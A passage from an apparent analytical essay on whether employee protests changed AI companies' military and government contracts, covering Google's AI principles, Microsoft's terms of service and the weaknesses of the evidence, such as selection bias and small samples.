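Employee protest led Google to adopt a list of AI applications it would not pursue, and the list stayed in place for more than six years after the protest. Google publicly cited the list as a reason for leaving JEDI, but it still signed the Nimbus contract. According to Turner, after Google signed the classified agreement, Demis Hassabis insisted that the company's principles "haven't changed", although Google had dropped the list's ban on weapons more than a year earlier.

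Microsoft's terms of service proved more useful than Google's principles because the customer had agreed to the terms. Microsoft could cut off an Israeli unit for breaking a rule in its contract, whereas Google had promised the public not to build certain things and kept the right to interpret that promise. Employees who want a limit to last would probably do better to ask for it in the contract, as Turner did, although the Pentagon punished Anthropic for demanding that kind of limit.

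### Problems with the evidence

Pi and colleagues acknowledge that their 43 cases favour high-profile disputes, and the nine cases here have the same bias. This may make protest look either more or less effective than it is, because outsiders miss both the quiet successes and the petitions that get few signatures and no reply. The Maven protest is probably the best known of the nine because it succeeded.

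There are also too few cases to estimate a success rate. Seven of the nine concern government contracts, and in one of those, staff protest was probably the main reason the company gave up the work. Even if the seven were a random sample, which they aren't, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate would run from under 1 percent to nearly 60 percent.

Some apparent successes are coincidences. Microsoft employees opposed the JEDI and Army headset contracts, and the company eventually lost both, but for reasons that had nothing to do with the protests.

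Several causes can also work together, so it is misleading to credit only one. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2022) summarises a paper on corporate governance that attributes the changes over Maven and facial recognition to workers acting alongside journalists, nonprofits and others. Workers often supply leaks and quotes, and the press makes the embarrassment public. If neither would have been enough alone, there may be no good way to divide the credit between them.

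Executives have an obvious reason to deny that protest moved them, but they sometimes also have reasons to exaggerate their employees' influence. An executive who wants to leave a contract for commercial reasons can please staff by presenting the decision as a matter of principle, and one who is negotiating with a customer can blame the engineers for a limit that managers also want.

Sworn testimony is harder to shape in this way, but Altman's dismissal is the only one of the nine cases with public testimony about employees' influence. There is none about Google's decision to leave Maven or Microsoft's decision to cut off the Israeli unit.
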